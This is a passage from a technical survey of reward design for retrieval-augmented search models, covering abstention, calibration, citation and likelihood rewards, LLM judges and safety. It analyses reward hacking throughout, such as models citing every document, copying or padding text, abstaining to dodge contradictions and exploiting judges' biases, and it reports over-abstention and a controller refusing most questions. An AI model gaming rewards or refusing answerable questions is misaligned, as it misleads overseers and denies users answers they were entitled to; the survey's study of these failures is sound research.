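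GRACE therefore starts from realistic search results. For each training question, human annotators had already marked the passages that support the answer and the key sentences in them. Five retrieval methods, ranging from a perfect one to a random one, each return five passages. The researchers then randomly split each method's results into two halves:

- **Evidence inserted.** If a supporting passage is missing, it replaces the lowest-ranked passage.
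- **Evidence withheld.** Distractors replace every supporting passage, so the set stays the same size.

In GRACE, the model can open with an evidence block that quotes the sentences it relies on, and then answer. Or it can open with a memory block that declares the evidence insufficient, and then answer as best it can from memory. Abstaining therefore doesn't necessarily mean refusing to answer. The user may still get an answer such as "1969", with a warning that the documents don't support it.

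The reward has stages, and a failure at one stage stops the count:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the required format | 0 |
| Follows the format but chooses the wrong form | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly uses the evidence | 1.5 + content score |

The content score is $\alpha\,R_{\text{evidence}} + \beta\,R_{\text{answer}}$, where each $R$ is ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far two texts share the same words in the same order. One compares the quoted sentences with the annotated ones, the other the answer with the reference answer. If the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1, the content score also lies between 0 and 1. Answers from memory earn no content score, so training gives the model no reason to practise recall. (This is a gate in the sense of a later section, since the choice of form decides whether content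 counts at all.)

The even split strengthens the incentive to judge evidence. In the test on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, ordinary retrieval found the annotated evidence for about 83% of questions. If training had the same mix, a model that always used the evidence would earn only 0.17 less per question than one with perfect judgement and equally good answers. With an even split, the difference is 0.5.

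### What the reward teaches an uncertain model

Suppose the model thinks that the evidence suffices with probability $p$, and expects a content score of $c$ if it does. The two forms then have expected rewards of

$$\text{use the evidence:}\quad p(1.5 + c) + (1-p)\,0.5 = 0.5 + p(1+c)$$

$$\text{declare it insufficient:}\quad p \times 0.5 + (1-p)\,1.5 = 1.5 - p$$

Using the evidence pays when $0.5 + p(1+c) > 1.5 - p$, that is, when

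$$p > \frac{1}{2+c}$$

The threshold is 1/2 when the expected content score is zero ($c = 0$) and falls to 1/3 when it is perfect ($c = 1$). If the model estimates a 40% chance that the evidence suffices and $c = 1$, using the evidence gives an average reward of 1.3, compared with 1.1 for declaring it insufficient. The model is therefore rewarded for answering from evidence that is probably insufficient. With $c = 0$, the average reward for using the evidence is only 0.9, so the model should abstain.

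The 0.5 for choosing the wrong form makes this a lenient standard for a search service. If wrongly claiming to have evidence earned −1.5 instead, and nothing else changed, the threshold would be 3/4 for $c = 0$ and 3/5 for $c = 1$.

The calculation assumes that training maximises the raw reward, but it doesn't quite do that. GRACE uses a variant of DAPO, which turns rewards into group-relative advantages as GRPO does. In a group of eight answers to one question, four might use the evidence and four might declare it insufficient. If the evidence suffices and $c = 1$, the rewards are 2.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If it doesn't suffice, the rewards are 0.5 and 1.5, and the advantages are −1 and +1. The content score therefore no longer affects the choice between answering and abstaining, and the incentives for each are equal at $p = 1/2$. Content scores vary within a real group,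 so the cancellation isn't exact, but the threshold in practice is probably much closer to 1/2 than the raw reward implies, though nobody seems to have measured it.

### GRACE against its rivals

The GRACE paper tests on QASPER and on the multi-page questions in HotpotQA. A question counts as answerable if the retriever found the annotated evidence. The table shows the percentage of responses that an LLM judge marked as correct. For an unanswerable question, a response is correct if it indicates that the evidence is missing.

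| Model | QASPER, answerable (1,200) | QASPER, unanswerable (251) | HotpotQA, answerable (296) | HotpotQA, unanswerable (204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 70.6 | 30.7 | 27.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 63.0 | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GRACE | 70.1 | 74.5 | 88.9 | 44.6 |
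| TrustAlign-8B | 9.7 | 97.6 | 22.6 | 88.7 |
| ARENA-8B | 69.2 | 0.4 | 87.8 | 0.0 |

The best result is Qwen3-4B on QASPER, where training gained almost 33 points on unanswerable questions and lost fewer than five on answerable ones. On HotpotQA, the prompted model was already good, and training gained 5.4 points on unanswerable questions. That is 11 questions out of 204, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

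Llama did worse on HotpotQA, where it recognised only 44.6% of the unanswerable questions after GRACE training, fewer than after supervised fine-tuning on GRACE's data. With answerable and unanswerable questions weighted equally, it averaged 66.7% after GRACE and 69.0% after fine-tuning. The evidence for the staged reward over supervised fine-tuning therefore comes mainly from Qwen and from QASPER.

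TrustAlign and ARENA fail in opposite ways. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and Bhardwaj, 2024) introduced TrustAlign, which trains models on preferred and rejected answers to cite well and refuse when they should. On QASPER, TrustAlign signalled missing evidence on 97.6% of unanswerable questions but got only 9.7% of the answerable ones right. Even when given the annotated evidence for every question, it answered only 18.0% correctly. ARENA-8B answered well when the evidence was there but almost never indicated when it was missing. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its reward, which makes no allowance for missing evidence, so in those cases the model can score only by inventing an answer.

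ARENA has much higher overall accuracy on QASPER than TrustAlign, 57.3% to 24.9%, because most of the questions are answerable. When answerable and unanswerable questions count equally, TrustAlign leads by 53.6% to 34.8%, but its score is only 3.6 points higher than the 50% a system would get by always abstaining.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to TrustAlign. Song and colleagues evaluated it on three other datasets, where 26 of 27 models trained this way clearly beat competing methods. It may cope badly with short factual questions, or with prompts that another group wrote. (The GRACE paper also gives the 7-billion-parameter TrustAlign model a balanced score of 38.4% on QASPER, although its two component scores average 61.1%. The correct figure would still be well below GRACE's.)

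GRACE acknowledges several limits. It reports only one run of each experiment, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the random seed, and it trains no model above eight billion parameters. The method also needs annotated evidence for every training question, which is available for Wikipedia questions but not for a search company's query logs. Finally, GRACE treats a question as "unanswerable" whenever the annotated passage is missing, so a model that correctly answers from another page is penalized.

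Chen and colleagues object to trained abstention more generally, arguing that it rewards a model for answering what it already knows and abstaining on what it doesn't, whatever the passages contain. This objection applies to methods that score only the final answer, but mostly not to GRACE, whose reward for choosing a form depends on whether the supporting passage is present. Their practical objections are stronger. A company has to repeat the training for every new model, can't apply it to a model it only rents, and may lose the behaviour when it later trains the model for something else.

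Their work also suggests that GRACE's training data could have taught the model to look for word overlap. When they replaced supporting passages in HotpotQA with distractors, the distractors usually shared fewer important words with the question. A score based only on the passage with the least overlap picked out the sufficient set 94.1% of the time. GRACE makes its insufficient examples similarly, though its distractors come from several retrievers and may be harder to spot. Its tests use cases where evidence was naturally missing, which limits how much this shortcut can inflate the scores, but the model could still have learned it.

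### Confidence when the documents are noisy

A system can also give an answer with a stated confidence and leave the decision to the reader. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measure this by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

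$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$. Suppose a model claims 90% confidence on 60 answers and gets 30 right, and claims 70% on another 40 and gets 20 right. Its error is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.32$.

Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters had average errors between 0.41 and 0.58 when given passages from real retrievers. In controlled tests, the researchers added two bad passages to one good one. False passages made the answers less reliable but left stated confidence about the same, while irrelevant passages raised stated confidence. More text seems to make a model more confident even when the text is useless.

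NOVA trains a model to follow three rules. If retrieved passages contradict each other, the model should answer from memory. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should answer from memory with the confidence it would have had without them. To produce training examples, the model responds to each question several times, each time judging every passage, answering, and stating its confidence. A filter discards responses that misjudge the passages or break the rules, then keeps the one for each question whose confidence is closest to 100% if the answer is right or 0% if it is wrong. This leaves about 2,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

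On test questions with artificial noise, the average error fell from 0.41 to 0.27 for Llama and from 0.37 to 0.26 for Qwen, with somewhat smaller gains for two reasoning models. The paper's "10.9%" improvement is the average drop of 0.109 on this scale. The drop is substantial, but every model's error stayed above 0.25, a level the paper calls unsatisfactory, citing earlier work. Putting the rules in the prompt lowered Llama's error to 0.31, so a good part of its improvement needed no training.

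NOVA's confidence measures whether an answer is correct, not whether the documents support it. A model that follows NOVA's rules perfectly could report 95% confidence in an answer that no retrieved page contains, so confidence is a poor substitute for a sufficiency check. Chen and colleagues tested this on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, which no model can have memorised. Four methods that judge the evidence from a generated answer, including the model's confidence in that answer, ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. RINSE ranked them correctly 77.3% of the time.

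The rule about contradictions is also risky for search, because when pages disagree about something that happened last week, the model's memory has no information about it.

### What abstention costs the user

If a user asks when a museum opened and the system replies that the sources don't contain the answer, even though page 3 gives the date, the user misses an available answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) calls this over-abstention and found large differences between models in how often they did it. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every planted contradiction and correctly abstained, but it also showed a strong tendency to abstain when it could have answered.

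Cautious checkers also reject sufficient evidence. The checker in *S2G-RAG* (2026) wrongly accepted only 6.4% of insufficient evidence sets on HotpotQA, but it rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. If 80% of queries have sufficient evidence, a service that abstained on this checker's verdict would give unsupported answers to about 1.3% of all queries and turn away about 25% that it could have answered. S2G-RAG instead searches again when the checker finds the evidence insufficient, so a wrong rejection adds time and expense but doesn't prevent the system from answering.

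A system that abstains more often can still give unsupported answers. When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of test cases where its confidence was highest, 16.4% of those answers lacked support.

Training can make a system refuse almost every question. Nunepalli (2026), in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a small controller to decide, for each question, how many passages to retrieve or whether to refuse. Under a reward that put heavy weight on low cost, it refused 95.5% of 200 test questions and answered 1.5% correctly, while a fixed rule of always retrieving two passages answered 25% correctly. Nunepalli attributes this to a reward that made refusal too attractive, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the controller also earned far less reward than the fixed rule (−0.364 against −0.017). It was trained to imitate the best action for each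 training question rather than to maximise the average reward, and it evidently imitated badly.

How cautious a system should be depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer be worth 1 to the user, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the answer is right with probability $q$, giving it pays when $q - \lambda(1-q) > 0$, or

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Someone looking for a free way to hear "Skibidi" loses little by trying the wrong app, so $\lambda$ might be 0.25, and the system should answer if it is more than 20% sure. For a question about the dose of a drug, $\lambda$ might be 9, and the system should be more than 90% sure. GRACE's reward applies the same penalty for a wrong judgement to every query. A separate checker with an adjustable threshold, like the one Joren and colleagues propose, could set a different standard for each type of query.

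How much abstaining hurts users also depends largely on what they get in place of a full answer. A system can answer the parts that the evidence covers, link to the most relevant pages, or give its best guess with a clear warning, as GRACE does. The warning helps only if people read it and take it seriously, which none of these experiments tested.

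## Turning factual support into a reward

In December 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked things up in a text-based browser and collected quotations as evidence, which let people check its claims without doing the research themselves. People compared pairs of its answers, and OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) had to back each answer with a verbatim quotation from a retrieved page, and people judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Both systems learned from what people found convincing, so a model could earn a higher reward by picking quotations that merely looked good. The WebGPT researchers warned that a capable model might cherry-pick its sources.

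Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, used string matching instead of human judges. As in NQ-Swap, they replaced the right answer in each document with a false one, then rewarded the model for giving the false answer and penalised it for giving the original answer or neither.

Their reward had a loophole that let a model repeat a short string, such as blank lines, endlessly. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because it stayed very small for repeated text, so the researchers had to add a separate penalty for collapsed output. Later signals have loopholes too. A model might raise its score by copying passages, saying less, citing everything or abstaining, without supporting its claims any better.

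### Full marks for a lucky guess

The simplest reward compares the final answer with an answer key and does not use the documents. Suppose a model makes five attempts to say when the Bob Marley Museum opened. The first finds a page that gives 1986 and reports it. The second searches, ignores the results and recalls 1986 from memory. The third recalls it without searching, and the fourth makes a lucky guess. The fifth faithfully reports the travel blog's 1987. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.5 for the first four and −2 for the fifth. Training therefore reinforces the lucky guess as much as the supported answer, and it discourages only the fifth, an attempt that followed its source. Without the fifth attempt, every advantage would be zero.

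In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured how this kind of training affects search agents, which are models that alternate between reasoning, searching and reading. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the reasoning after each search was grounded in that search's results. The table shows results on Natural Questions.

| Agent | Exact match | Reasoning grounded in the retrieved text |
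|---|---|---|
| ReSearch-7B | 39.6% | 70.7% |
| DeSA-7B | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| Search-R1-7B | 48.0% | 68.5% |
| Search-R1-7B, with an added reward for correct format | 48.8% | 24.1% |

In the last two rows, adding a reward for format raised accuracy only slightly but cut the share of grounded reasoning by almost two thirds. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed that drop. When Zhou and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the model often went from one search to the next without discussing the results, and tended to search until it reached the limit. The low score therefore partly reflects missing reasoning, and doesn't show that the model answered from memory.

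### Paying for citations

A simple way to reward support is to check whether the answer cites the right documents. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, write this reward as

$$R_{\text{cite}} = \frac{\text{supporting documents that the answer cites}}{\text{all supporting documents}}$$

They call this reward citation recall, but it differs from the citation recall in the audits, which was the share of claims with a supporting citation. The program that computes the reward only looks for markers such as "[doc 3]" anywhere in the answer. It doesn't check which claim a marker is attached to, or whether the cited document supports that claim.

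The obvious way to exploit a reward for citation recall is to cite every retrieved document. If only two of ten documents support the answer, citing all ten earns a perfect score, although only 20% of the citations are useful. Combining recall and precision into an F1 score would lower the score to 0.33, but the model could still write the answer from memory and add the two correct citations afterwards.

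Tan and colleagues found that rewarding citation recall did little for faithfulness. They tested it on PRGB, which uses placeholders so that models can't answer from memory. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 74.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.9% after further training with this reward. Training on correct answers alone raised the score to 76.6%.

### Measuring whether the documents changed the answer

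CTRL-RAG's own reward comes from the probabilities that the model gives to its answer. As in context-aware decoding, it compares predictions with and without evidence, but it uses the difference in training instead of at answer time. The system computes the log-probability of the whole answer with all the documents present, then again with one supporting document removed. It repeats this for each supporting document and uses the one whose removal hurts most:

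$$E(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{all documents}) - \min_{d} \log P(y \mid \text{all documents except } d)$$

The reward is $E(y)/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, or zero if $E(y)$ is below a threshold.

Suppose a nine-token answer says that the museum opened in 1986, and its log-probability is −3 with all the pages and −12 without the museum's own page (the numbers are invented). Then $E = 9$, so the page made this answer about 8,000 times as likely, and the reward is $9/3 = 3$. If the model could already give the date without the page, removing the page might lower the log-probability only to −3.5, so $E$ would be 0.5 and might fall below the threshold. The reward therefore targets the causal condition in Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation.

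A model can still raise this score by copying. Words copied from a page are very likely when the page is present and unlikely without it, so a long quotation scores highly whether or not it answers the question. When Tan and colleagues left out the division by $\sqrt{T}$, the model quickly learned to write verbose, repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length. Dividing by $T$ instead kept answer length constant but slowed learning considerably. With $\sqrt{T}$, answers got longer at first, then their length leveled off.

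The square root weakens the incentive to write more but doesn't remove it. Adding a token raises the reward whenever its contribution to $E$ is more than half the average contribution of the tokens so far. In the example, a 36-token answer with the same average would have a reward of $36/6 = 6$, twice that of the short one. Training also ran without the KL penalty, which is one of the usual safeguards against reward hacking but conflicts with a reward for making certain answers more probable.

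The table compares the rewards on seven question sets, including PRGB. The eight-billion-parameter model answered directly, and the 30-billion-parameter model reasoned before answering.

| Training | 8B, average | 8B, PRGB | 30B, average | 30B, PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.0 | 74.1 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| + correct answer | 77.0 | 76.6 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| + citation recall | 77.2 | 74.9 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
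| + contrastive likelihood | 79.7 | 76.6 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| + contrastive likelihood and correct answer | 80.4 | 77.6 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

The evidence for contrastive likelihood is stronger with the larger model, where it beat the correctness reward by 3.6 points on PRGB. With the smaller model, the two rewards tied on PRGB, although Tan and colleagues describe a lead of more than three points there in every comparison. Contrastive likelihood did lead by 2.7 points on average with the smaller model, but almost all of that lead came from PubMed, a biomedical question set. On the other six sets, contrastive likelihood averaged 80.4 and correctness averaged 80.2.

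In a separate analysis, a model trained this way answered 83.8% of questions correctly with documents and 27.9% without them. A comparable instruction-tuned model scored 72.0% and 29.1%. So this training seems to have improved the model's use of documents without teaching it more facts.

Contrastive likelihood also rewards an answer supported by a false page. If the correct year is 1986 but the page gives 1987, an answer of 1987 earns a high reward. Tan and colleagues call such an answer "faithfully wrong". A model that correctly answers 1986 despite the evidence may earn nothing. Also requiring the answer to be correct removes the reward for 1987 during training, where an answer key exists, but does not fix the missing reward for 1986.

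Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, test the documents' influence more directly. They stop an agent just before its final answer, delete everything it retrieved, leave its reasoning in place, and see whether the answer changes. Because doing this for every training answer would take a lot of compute, they run the test on a sample and train a small classifier, called a readout, to predict the result from the model's internal state. A second readout predicts whether the model could have answered the question without searching.

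Call the first prediction $d$ and the second $b$, both between 0 and 1. Wrong answers earn less than any correct one, and correct answers earn

$$\text{after searching: } 1 + \lambda\, d\,(1-b) - \eta c, \qquad \text{without searching: } 1 + \alpha b$$

where $c$ is 1 if the model searched more than once and 0 otherwise. Take $\lambda = \alpha = 0.5$, one search and $d = 0.9$, all invented. For an obscure fact with $b = 0.1$, searching earns 1.41 and answering directly earns 1.05. For a familiar one with $b = 0.9$, searching earns 1.05 and answering directly earns 1.45.

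For familiar facts, the highest reward goes to a correct answer with no retrieved support. This makes sense for an assistant that should avoid pointless searches, but it is an odd incentive for a service that promises sources.

On Natural Questions, the three-billion-parameter Search-G1 model got 45.3% of answers exactly right, compared with 40.2% for the same model trained with GPT-5 as a judge of evidence support. It also searched about a third less. But when people checked answers to 600 shared questions, they found 36.0% of Search-G1's and 35.5% of the other model's both correct and supported, effectively a tie. Search-G1's main advantage over the GPT-5 judge in this comparison is therefore cost, since it scores training answers without calling a judge.

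Because the deletion test keeps the model's reasoning, a model that restates a fact before answering could seem not to need the document, and one that hides its reasoning could seem to rely on the document more than it does. Cheng and colleagues checked this by deleting the reasoning too, or by changing how the model chose its words. The results agreed with the original test in 93–96% of cases, so the problem seems small for these models. They acknowledge that an answer may also change because the prompt looks strange without its documents.

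A more serious problem is that the readouts become less accurate as training changes the model. AUC is the probability that a readout scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After 150 training updates, readouts fitted at the start had AUCs of only 0.59–0.61 for reliance on evidence and 0.48–0.50 for the need to search, a decline that a check done only before training would have missed. Refitting the readouts every 25 updates on 300 separate questions kept their AUCs at 0.88–0.89 and 0.79–0.80, respectively.

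### Withholding the reward for any error

The signals above need annotated documents or an answer key, which are rarely available for long, open-ended answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a language model to check the whole answer against web pages. Before training, they search Google for pages related to each question and store up to ten. During training, a keyword search picks the eight stored excerpts that best match the model's answer, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checks the answer against them for contradictions. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise, so an answer with one wrong date gets the same reward as a completely invented one.

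This rule penalises contradiction rather than lack of support. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, 2.7% of claims contradicted a cited page and 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages. A verifier reading the same pages would not penalise the unsupported 7.0%. The models in this experiment also answered from memory, without seeing retrieved documents, so the results may not fully apply to generative search.

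Chen and colleagues compared their binary reward with a continuous one, VeriScore, which splits the answer into claims and scores it by the share that the pages support. They also tried an LLM judge of general quality. The table's last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges answers to everyday requests against a reference model's answers.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
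|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| General quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

VeriScore reduced false claims nearly as much in long answers, but the answers became worse. The model learned to raise the share of supported claims by adding true statements that had little to do with the question and by replacing informative details with generalities that could hardly be false.

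The binary reward also made the model say less. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer false claims per biography. Developers who tracked only length would have seen this as a loss of more than half the content.

However, answers can become too short. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with five claims receives the reward 59% of the time, and one with thirty receives it 4% of the time. With a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its win rate fell. Tripling the coefficient prevented this. The main results for the eight-billion-parameter model were obtained with the weaker penalty and without this problem, so the right strength evidently varies between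 models. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%, which offers some further protection.

Abstaining is an even easier way to avoid contradictions, since "I don't know" always earns 1. GRACE, by contrast, pays more for a good supported answer than for correctly declaring the evidence insufficient. It may seem surprising that a model trained on the binary reward ever answers at all, but the KL penalty explains it. In theory, the model that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence gives each answer the probability

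$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Right answers and abstentions both earn 1, so both grow by the same factor and keep their original proportions. Suppose the starting model answers one question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 75% of the time, and abstains 5% of the time. Once the wrong answers have gone, it answers correctly 80% of the time and abstains 20%. On a harder question, where it started with 1% correct and 5% abstentions, it ends up abstaining 83% of the time.

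Real training stops well short of this, but the results follow the same pattern. On PopQA, the reported rates imply the following outcomes for every 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| After training | 18 | 27 | 55 |

The model lost about two right answers but avoided 44 wrong ones. When the researchers told it to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't erased the facts it had learned.

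Chen and colleagues also tested which part of the design matters. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward, with a threshold of 0.5, still made answers worse. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction also made them worse, again by encouraging true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated the whole answer's factuality from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The benefit seems to come from checking the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit.

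### Scoring the steps before the answer

A search agent can also earn rewards for its intermediate steps. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou and colleagues propose VERITAS, which adds a reward when the reasoning after a search follows from the search results. In some runs, it adds another when the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning before it. They considered a third reward, for searching for information the agent had identified as missing in its reasoning, but the agents already did this well.

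Calling Claude for every reasoning step would be too expensive, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and used most of them to train a smaller judge. They gave the judge's score a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Averaged over seven question sets, the share of grounded reasoning rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. Three repeat runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the small gain in accuracy looks stable.

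The gain in grounding is harder to interpret because the same small judge scored the model during both training and evaluation. The model could have produced the same gain by learning to write reasoning that this judge scores highly, even if the reasoning was no better grounded.

There is some evidence that this can happen. When Zhou and colleagues applied the grounding reward from the first step instead of phasing it in after the first pass through the training data, grounding rose to 76.6% but exact match was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking. But accuracy was no lower than with the correctness reward alone, so the model may really have become more faithful and gained less accuracy. People, or at least another judge, would need to read the transcripts to decide between these explanations.

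A model can earn either reward through a shortcut. It can satisfy the first by restating the retrieved passage without inferring anything from it. The second only checks for matching text, so a model could list every candidate answer in its reasoning, choose any of them, and still be rewarded. For example, "The museum opened in 1986 or 1987" would count as support for either year.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rewards the agent for what it finds instead of what it writes. A correctness reward gives nothing to every failed attempt, even one that found most of the evidence. The paper's coverage reward splits a question into subquestions and gives credit for each one whose annotated passages the agent has retrieved. In one example, the agent has to find the dynasty of the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174. It retrieves a passage identifying the king and another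 giving the father's dynasty, but none linking the two men, so it earns two thirds of the credit. Retrieving the same passage again earns no more credit.

Giving this credit to the search that found the evidence raised average F1 from 51.3 to 54.3. The agents retrieved more of the evidence, but when both groups had found the same amount, they answered about as well as agents rewarded only for correct answers. Rewarding coverage therefore seems to improve searching far more than reading. The researchers also tried a signal that needs no annotated passages. It checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, so a page about some other event in 1986 would earn credit for the museum question.

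### How far to trust the judge

When an LLM judge scores the answers, its mistakes become part of the reward. RedNote calibrates its judges with the two groups of annotators described earlier, only one of which sees the judge's reasoning. An annotator who doesn't see it might accept the claim that bacteria caused the bumps on a succulent because it sounds plausible, while one who does is more likely to spot the error. Disagreements between the groups also reveal gaps in the scoring rules.

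Wu and colleagues compared the resulting judges with two alternatives. One is a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before scoring. The other writes a checklist for each query and scores the answer against it. The table shows how often each method agreed with human experts.

| What the judge checks | Generative reward model | Checklist | RedNote's judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 52.9% | 66.8% | 91.9% |
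| Hallucinations in highlights | 49.3% | 69.1% | 92.9% |
| Contradictions within the answer | 59.7% | 64.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreement with general knowledge | 84.2% | 84.2% | 85.8% |

The gap on hallucinated claims is very large. If the test contained equal numbers of good and bad cases, the generative reward model did little better than chance. The last row is less impressive. Two different methods both score 84.19% before rounding, which would be quite a coincidence unless both gave nearly every case the same verdict. If so, RedNote's judges were only slightly better than a rule that always gives the most common label.

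Wu and colleagues credit the human calibration for their judges' advantage. That is plausible, but the systems also differ in how they split up and score the task, so the comparison can't show how much calibration contributed.

Even when a judge is 91.9% accurate, the probability that a claim it flags is actually unsupported depends on what share of all claims are unsupported. Suppose 5% of 10,000 claims are unsupported, and the judge is wrong 8.12% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims.

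| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 unsupported claims | 459 | 41 |
| 9,500 supported claims | 771 | 8,729 |

Only 459 of the 1,230 flagged claims, or 37%, are actually unsupported. If 30% of the model's claims were unsupported, 83% of flags would be correct, but if only 1% were unsupported, just 10% of flags would be. As training makes unsupported claims rarer, a growing share of the judge's penalties therefore falls on claims that are supported.

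If the judge's mistakes are random, they weaken the reward, but over many answers training still favors supported claims. A supported claim passes 91.88% of the time and an unsupported one 8.12% of the time, so the average difference in reward is still 84% of what a perfect judge would give. Systematic mistakes are much worse because the model can learn to exploit them. If a judge tends to pass claims that include an exact number, the model will learn to supply numbers. The style preference that Chen and colleagues' model exploited was a mistake of this kind.

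Random errors by the judge also do more harm when one flagged claim cancels the whole reward. If a judge with this error rate checked claims separately, an answer with 12 supported claims would pass every check only $0.9188^{12} \approx 36\%$ of the time, while an answer with three would pass 78% of the time. The model would learn to write short answers even if it never made an unsupported claim. Chen and colleagues check the whole answer at once, which keeps errors from compounding across separate checks, though a long answer probably still gives their verifier more chances to make a mistake.

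These judges are often checked against only a small number of human labels. For VERITAS, one of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with the small judge on 91 of them and with Claude, its teacher model, on 85. With so few examples, the small judge's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 95%. On Natural Questions, it agreed with a larger Claude judge on 88% of cases when the reasoning came from ordinary Search-R1, but on only 73% when it came from the version trained with a format reward. A judge that works well at the start of training may therefore become less reliable as the model's writing changes.

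Using a different judge for the final evaluation helps reveal such problems. Chen and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B and measured false claims with OpenAI models, so their results don't depend on a single judge. Wu and colleagues scored their trained models with the same judges that had supplied the reward. But they also had experts compare answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which system wrote them, and the experts preferred the trained model too.

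### When the verifier has to search

A judge that reads only the writer's documents will pass a false claim copied from one of them. A verifier that does its own search might catch the error, but if that search returns poor evidence, the retrieval noise can damage the training signal instead of just one answer.

In the museum example, if the verifier finds only the blog that says 1987, the right answer gets a reward of 0 and the wrong one gets 1. If it finds nothing relevant, both answers get 1, which is less harmful because a group with equal rewards gives GRPO no training signal. If it finds one page for each year, both answers contradict a page and may get 0, while "I don't know" gets 1. Conflicting sources could therefore train a model to abstain even when the better source has the answer.

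Chen and colleagues had an easier retrieval problem than a live search service would. They used each question's reference answer to search for pages, and dropped any question for which they found fewer than three. A search company training on its query logs has no reference answers, and its system most needs to improve on questions with few good pages.

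## Safety as a goal separate from factual support

A search answer is safe if it does not help anyone cause serious harm and if a user who acts on it will not come to serious harm. Safety is separate from factual support because it depends on what people can do with an answer, not on how the answer relates to the retrieved documents. An answer can be correct and fully supported, and still help someone commit a crime.

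| Answer | Supported? | Correct? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for secretly tracking a person, copied accurately from a web page | Yes | Yes | No |
| The year of Bob Marley's death, given from memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dangerously high dose of a medicine, given as the normal one | Only if a page makes the same mistake | No | No, because it is false |
| "I can't help with that", in reply to a question about removing a wasps' nest | Makes no claim | Makes no claim | Usually, but it is useless |

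Rewarding factual support makes the first case worse, since instructions are more dangerous when the model copies them accurately. In the third case, the error causes the danger, so correcting the dose would remove it. The last case shows why developers can't train for safety alone, since a model could earn a perfect safety score by refusing every question.

### When the factual error is the danger

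In RedNote's succulent case, the baseline model called a fungal disease bacterial and therefore recommended antibiotics. Wu and colleagues present this as a failure of both factual accuracy and safety, and the two goals do coincide here, because correcting the fact also corrects the treatment. Rewarding answers supported by Document 2 would be enough if that document describes a fungus, but it would train the model to keep recommending antibiotics if the document describes bacteria. A similar mistake about a human infection could keep a patient from getting effective treatment.

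Even in this case, the correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether the answer is safe. SearchLLM's printed answer recommends spraying carbendazim or chlorothalonil, both chemical fungicides, but includes no advice on handling them.

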